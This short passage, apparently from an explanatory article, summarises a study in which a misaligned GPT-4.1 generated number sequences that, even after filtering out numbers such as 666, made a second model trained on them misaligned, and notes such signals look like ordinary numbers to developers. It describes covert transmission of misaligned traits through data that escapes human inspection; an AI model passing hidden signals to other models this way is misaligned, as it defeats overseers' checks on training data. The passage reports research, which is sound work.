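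Inspecting the data may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 187, the California penal code section for murder. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

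Signals of this kind work mainly when both models started from the same weights. The numbers are a short message that an unrelated model generally can't decode, and developers checking the file would see an ordinary list of numbers.
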